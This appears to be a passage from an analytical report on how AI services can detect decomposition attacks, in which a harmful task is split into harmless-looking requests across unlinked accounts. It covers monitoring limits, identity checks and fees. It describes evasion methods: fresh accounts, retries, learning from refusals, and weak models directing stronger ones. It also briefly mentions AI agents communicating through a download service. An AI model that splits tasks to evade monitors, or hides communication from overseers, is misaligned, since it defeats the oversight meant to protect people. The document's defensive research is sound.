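When the steps of a plan are useless apart, the harm comes with the last step, so a monitor can prevent it by detecting the plan before then. When small amounts add up, the harm grows along with the evidence. A monitor that needs to see 20 small thefts before it can distinguish them from rounding errors will be too late to prevent at least the first 19. Dai and colleagues met the same problem when preparing ReDiR's training data, and had to discard conversations in which earlier actions had already caused the harm, because controlling the next action could no longer prevent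 it.

Reviewing steps in batches adds to the delay. At times, the group that misused Claude Code for espionage had it make several requests a second. At two steps a second, an agent can take 3,600 steps in 30 minutes.

Guards can reduce the loss by reviewing reversible steps in batches and checking irreversible ones, such as outside emails and payments, before they happen. An office could hold every outside email for a few minutes while the monitor reads the record, which would delay suppliers' answers slightly.

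Such a delay works well in the example of the two random numbers. If the record includes the calculation that produced the second number, a monitor that detects the plan only once the second email is waiting to be sent can still keep the salary secret.

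## When the steps cannot be tied to one actor

A monitor can hold back the second random number because both emails come from one agent and appear in one record. A company that offers an AI model to the public often has no such record. One person can send requests from several accounts and combine the answers offline, and several people can share one account.

*Linkage* is the ability to tell that several steps belong to the same actor or plan. Every rule that adds up steps by person or by job depends on it. A bank can total a customer's deposits for the day only if it knows which deposits are theirs, and monitors that read a whole history work only if someone has put the right steps into that history.

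### Two ways to count wrongly

Suppose the two queries that together reveal Anna's salary come from different managers. One asks for her office's total pay, and the other asks for the total without her. If the firm keeps a separate record of queries for each manager, it allows both, and the managers can share the answers to work out her salary. If it keeps one record for all managers, it refuses the second query, even though the two may never have met and the second may only have wanted a budget for a team that Anna is about to leave.

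The separate records split one plan into parts that each pass review, while the single record combines queries from unrelated people and makes them look guilty. The firm can reduce one of these errors by changing how it groups queries, but this increases the other. It can reduce both only by learning more about who is working with whom.

Some actors already control many accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported on campaigns that collected Claude's answers in bulk to train rival models. The campaigns used resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that such networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms. These campaigns were copying a model, not splitting up a harmful task, but the same accounts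 would work for both. A reseller's account can also carry requests from several customers, so the company may miss the links between one actor's accounts while also attributing several customers' requests to a single actor.

### Identical requests, different outcomes

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, argue that for some attacks no monitor can avoid these errors. Suppose a harmful task has three pieces, each of which honest people also ask for, and three new accounts each request a different piece. The accounts might belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never do. The service receives the same words in the same order from the same accounts either way, so any rule based on what it receives will make the same decisions. Allowing all three requests lets the single owner complete the harmful task, while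 blocking any of them refuses a harmless person if the accounts belong to strangers.

Suppose three accounts would send the same requests whether they belonged to one person or to three. Anything the service computes from those requests, such as a risk score, a summary, or the model's own draft answers, would then also be the same in both cases. A rule that decides at random would reach each decision with the same probability in both. To distinguish the cases, the service needs information from outside the requests, such as proof that one person paid for all three accounts.

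The Irish planning authorities could add up the neighbours' forests without asking who had planned them. Individually harmless answers from an AI model, however, cause harm only if they reach the same person, who combines them where the service cannot monitor him.

A firm that runs its own agents can connect related steps more easily than a public service can, because it creates the agents' accounts and can label each step with its job. Even then, separate jobs can combine, as when OpenAI's agents began using a download service to communicate with one another.

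### How many harmless requests the service must block

The service can still stop the attack if it also refuses some honest people. Sun and colleagues calculate how many, assuming that the attacker tries each piece once, that no piece belongs to two tasks, and that the attacker's request for a piece looks the same as honest requests for it.

Suppose honest users send one request for the first piece of a task, four for the second and ten for the third. The cheapest way to stop the task is to block every request for the first piece, the attacker's and the honest user's alike. That costs one harmless request. Adding up the cheapest cost for every task gives D, the number of harmless requests the service must block to stop them all. If B is the expected number it actually blocks, the lowest attack success it can achieve is

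attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

Attack success here means the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task. A service can reach this limit by making one random choice for all tasks together. With probability B/D, it blocks the piece of each task that has the fewest honest requests, and otherwise it blocks nothing. It can't do better because it doesn't know which request is the attacker's, so to block his request with probability r, it must on average block the same share r of the honest requests for that piece.

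One of their cases has 91 tasks split into 365 pieces, with one harmless request for each piece. Stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.9%. If the service may block only 1% of them, B, the number it may block, is 3.65, and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

The result is less severe if tasks have pieces in common, since blocking one piece can then stop several tasks. Of the 11,393 harmless requests that Sun and colleagues collected for their experiment, stopping every task also blocks 17.5% when no pieces are shared and 13.4% when 80% of pieces are shared.

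### When ordinary users come back

The formula assumes that honest requests come from new accounts, as the attacker's do. But many honest users keep the same account, and their history can greatly help a service distinguish them from attackers. For example, if a security firm has asked for the same kind of help every week for a year, and the attacker's account was opened this morning, the service can allow the firm's request and refuse the attacker's without understanding either request any better.

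In the most favourable case, all the honest requests for a piece come from one stable, recognisable source. The service picks one piece of each task and refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar source. This stops every attack and refuses one honest request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (0.8%).

Real users are unlikely to be that orderly. Sun and colleagues also randomly assigned harmless requests to accounts in hundreds of ways, and applied a rule against newcomers that could block at most 1% of harmless requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the arrangements gave rates between 36% and 91%. The rule also puts the whole burden on honest newcomers, and an attacker could evade it by opening accounts months ahead.

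### What repeated attempts do

An attacker whose request is refused can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give him about a 90% chance of getting through at least once. To prevent this, the service has to refuse the request every time, which also shuts out honest users it can't distinguish from him.

Honest users try again too, so each person the service shuts out uses up more of its limit on blocked requests. Let β be the share of harmless requests it blocks, d the share it would have to block to stop everything if everyone tried once, and R the number of attempts each person makes before giving up. The formula becomes

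attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

The table applies the two formulas. The last column assumes that the service may block 1% of harmless requests.

| Where harmless requests come from | Attempts | Harmless requests blocked to stop everything | Attack success at the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, one request per piece | 1 | 24.9% | 96% |
| New accounts, 11,393 requests | 1 | 17.5% | 94% |
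| Recognisable sources, 11,393 requests | 1 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Recognisable sources, 11,393 requests | 2 | 1.6% | 37% |
| Recognisable sources, 11,393 requests | 16 | 11.4% | 92% |

The results get worse in the last three rows because every blocked request is counted. A service could instead count each honest user who never gets through as one failure, no matter how many times they tried. Sun and colleagues show that R then drops out of the formula, so retries don't hurt an ideal defender. Which count is fairer depends on whether the tenth refusal hurts an honest user as much as the first, which it probably doesn't.

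The attacker also learns from retries, because each decision shows him whether a particular way of asking works. The service never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attack or turned away a legitimate customer. In simulations, a standard learning program that received only the service's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always asked in the same way.

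### The test with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested defences on programming tasks related to computer security, run in a sandbox. Two commercial models had refused each task as a whole, and the attacker's own model, with its refusals removed, could not do it alone. But that model could split the task into pieces that the commercial service would supply, and the assembled program passed its tests. Of the 491 tasks they screened, 262 met these conditions. They used the 91 for which every piece had at least ten matching harmless requests. A harmless request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request.

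The researchers kept the stream of requests fixed and rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so no defence could succeed by recognising the attacker's style. They compared ten policies: no defence, eight working defences, and an idealised monitor that was given the exact piece each request supplied. A defence could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

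With the best working defence within both limits, the attack success rate was still 97.6% on the 21 tasks held back for evaluation. On 23 tasks of kinds new to the defences, the rate was at least 99% after one attempt and 100% after two.

The idealised monitor made each of the two linkage errors, depending on how it kept records. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each piece.

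Five of the eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic almost perfectly. The main problem was that they couldn't tell the attacker's request for a piece from an honest one. Several had seemed able to, until the researchers noticed that all the harmless requests began with the same 162 characters, left over from the process that generated them. Without that opening, the scores were close to chance.

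The study is a preprint that covers one narrow field and uses requests written by language models. Four of the defences used small language models, with about 2 billion parameters, to judge requests, and these models read only the first 400 characters of each one. Stronger judges might do better, though the idealised monitor's results suggest they would soon run into the same difficulty.

The experiment's main limitation is that it assumes attackers look like ordinary users, which rotating the roles guarantees. Real attackers make mistakes, such as reusing a payment card, working at odd hours, or sending requests faster than a person can type. Anthropic caught the espionage group that misused Claude Code because its activity was sustained. The experiment measures what happens when an attacker leaves no such traces, and nobody has published figures on how often attackers manage that.

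The share of harmless requests blocked looks much smaller when a company counts all its traffic. In one of the simulated streams, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so if the idealised monitor blocked a quarter of them, it would block about one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can make a monitor's burden look small, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the measured share without changing which attacks succeed. The burden also falls entirely on the honest people who need the pieces, however much other traffic there is. A company might still accept this when the harm is grave and such people are few.

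### Linking requests by what they seem to be for

When a service cannot tell which accounts belong to the same actor, it can try to link the requests themselves. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small language model to find earlier requests that serve the same purpose as a new one, even if they concern different subjects. For example, questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale websites could all help someone sell fake concert tickets. A second model then judges whether the new request and the earlier ones are harmful in combination.

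The first model's top ten results included 77% of a request's companions, and 65% after another model had reworded the requests. A general-purpose search model more than 25 times its size found 72% and 59%. Finding more companions also improved the judgments. Given one earlier request, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, detected 50% of the harmful cases. Given five, it detected 77%, and 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful. It did only slightly better when the researchers gave it five requests known to belong together.

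When Liao and colleagues hid the pieces among 50,000 real chatbot requests, the method's top result still belonged to the right task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added five requests for each piece that looked similar but served another purpose. With further competing tasks added, the five search models they compared got the top result right for 88% to 96% of harmless requests, but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

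This does not refute the two-worlds argument, because the added look-alikes came from other tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues' matched requests are all for exactly the same piece. A search by purpose would correctly group those requests, but the judge still couldn't tell whether one person or five had sent them.

How much this matters depends on how often honest people ask for the pieces. Suppose a task has five pieces, and honest users request each about once a month, independently. All five will turn up in the same week by chance about once in 2,600 weeks, so a complete set is good evidence of a plan even if nobody knows who sent it. If honest users request each piece a hundred times a day, a complete set turns up every day and isn't evidence of a plan. The experiment with the 91 tasks supports this. With only one matched harmless request for each of the attacker's, the two best defences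 within the limits left attack success at 40% and 65% after one attempt, and at 84% and 100% after five.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on agents in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor scores each conversation for suspicion and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together. About 99% of requests never reach this second stage, so most users notice no delay.

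The attacks came from a program in which a weaker model directed stronger ones that were not told the goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed the stronger models. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, grouping raised the share of attacks caught from 55% to 65.8%, while the monitor wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. At ten to one, the monitor with grouping caught 81% to 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for the ordinary monitor at a similar rate of wrongful refusals. The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large company's traffic may contain far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack counted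 as caught once the monitor had refused any one of its harmful requests, but an attacker with spare accounts can carry on after a single refusal.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that differently worded pieces could end up in separate groups, which delayed the alarm, so the researchers changed the grouping. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to get past a model's refusals tend to reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that grouping does not solve the problem. It relies on attackers leaving similar pieces, which many real attackers probably do.

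Both methods require a service to keep and search its users' conversations. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention and access to the records among the unsolved problems. They describe their method as a way to decide what deserves a closer look, and warn that the method may combine unrelated requests from honest people into something that appears harmful.

### Identity checks

The other approach is to find out who is asking, and Anthropic has begun to check some users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when needed, such as during an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying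 that a July change to its privacy policy affected only a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's own page describes wider use of identity checks, including for access to certain capabilities and as part of routine checks.

Identity checks make it much harder for one person to hold 20,000 accounts, and they give a service what it needs to recognise honest users when they return. But they only link accounts to people, so they can't identify who is involved in a plan. Three accomplices with real passports still appear unrelated, and someone with stolen documents looks like an honest customer.

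Identity verification reduces privacy, and SC Media notes that users have criticised how long Persona keeps data. It also limits access, because some people have no suitable document and others may be afraid to show one. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* relays unconfirmed reports that some holders of Russian passports lost their accounts after verification, including people living in countries where Claude is available. Anthropic has not explained those cases.

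The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against requiring such checks widely. The institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the US bank reports that people avoid by splitting their deposits. By its count, the system cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations. The last figure understates the benefit because it leaves out other agencies and any crime the reports deterred. The objection to keeping records is stronger, because a company that logs which customers are testing which systems for weaknesses has compiled a list that any intruder would want, and researchers who know about the log may stop asking.

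### Permits, fees and shared records

A service could check a few sensitive uses more closely while checking less about users in general. The Cato Institute imagines a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who both ask a model to map the hospital's network. It concludes that companies cannot tell them apart, because criminals will pretend to be honest customers. But the company can ask the hospital whether it authorized the work. This kind of confirmation was missing when the espionage group claimed to work for security firms, and a company can get it even if it cannot link the group's accounts.

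Permits take time and expose a client's plans to the AI company. They also favour established firms over students and independent researchers, who may have nobody to vouch for them. They work only if some piece of the plan is sensitive enough to justify a permit. The fraudsters who used AI models to apply for remote jobs, for example, would not need one, because nobody will require a permit for cover letters.

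Making new accounts expensive hinders any plan that uses many of them. An attacker who needs six pieces and makes up to 16 attempts at each, always from a new account, may need 96 accounts. These would cost less than $100 at a dollar each and $4,800 at $50 each. At the higher price, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost a million dollars. An honest user pays only once, but $50 is still too much for many students and for people in poorer countries. A waiting period before a new account can be used for sensitive requests costs no money, but it delays honest newcomers and barely hinders an attacker who plans ahead. Neither measure would stop a government that wanted a few hundred accounts.

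None of this helps much if the attacker takes the next piece to another company. Providers could share warnings about banned users, or records that would let them recognise the same person, but Anthropic currently says that it does not share identity data with anyone else unless the law requires it. Sharing would also spread mistakes, since a researcher wrongly banned by one company could lose access to all of them. Sun and colleagues mention credentials that protect privacy as one possible way to link steps to the same person, but they did not test any. In principle, such a credential could show that somebody has not already opened an account, while keeping his identity hidden. No arrangement between providers covers a model that the attacker has downloaded and runs himself.

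Identity checks are most justified for people who regularly ask for sensitive help. These people send many of the requests that a service would otherwise have to refuse, and once verified they can work without interruption. The Cato Institute accepts such checks for partners who get early access to the most capable systems. Someone with a single question gains much less from handing over a passport and may reasonably prefer to be refused.
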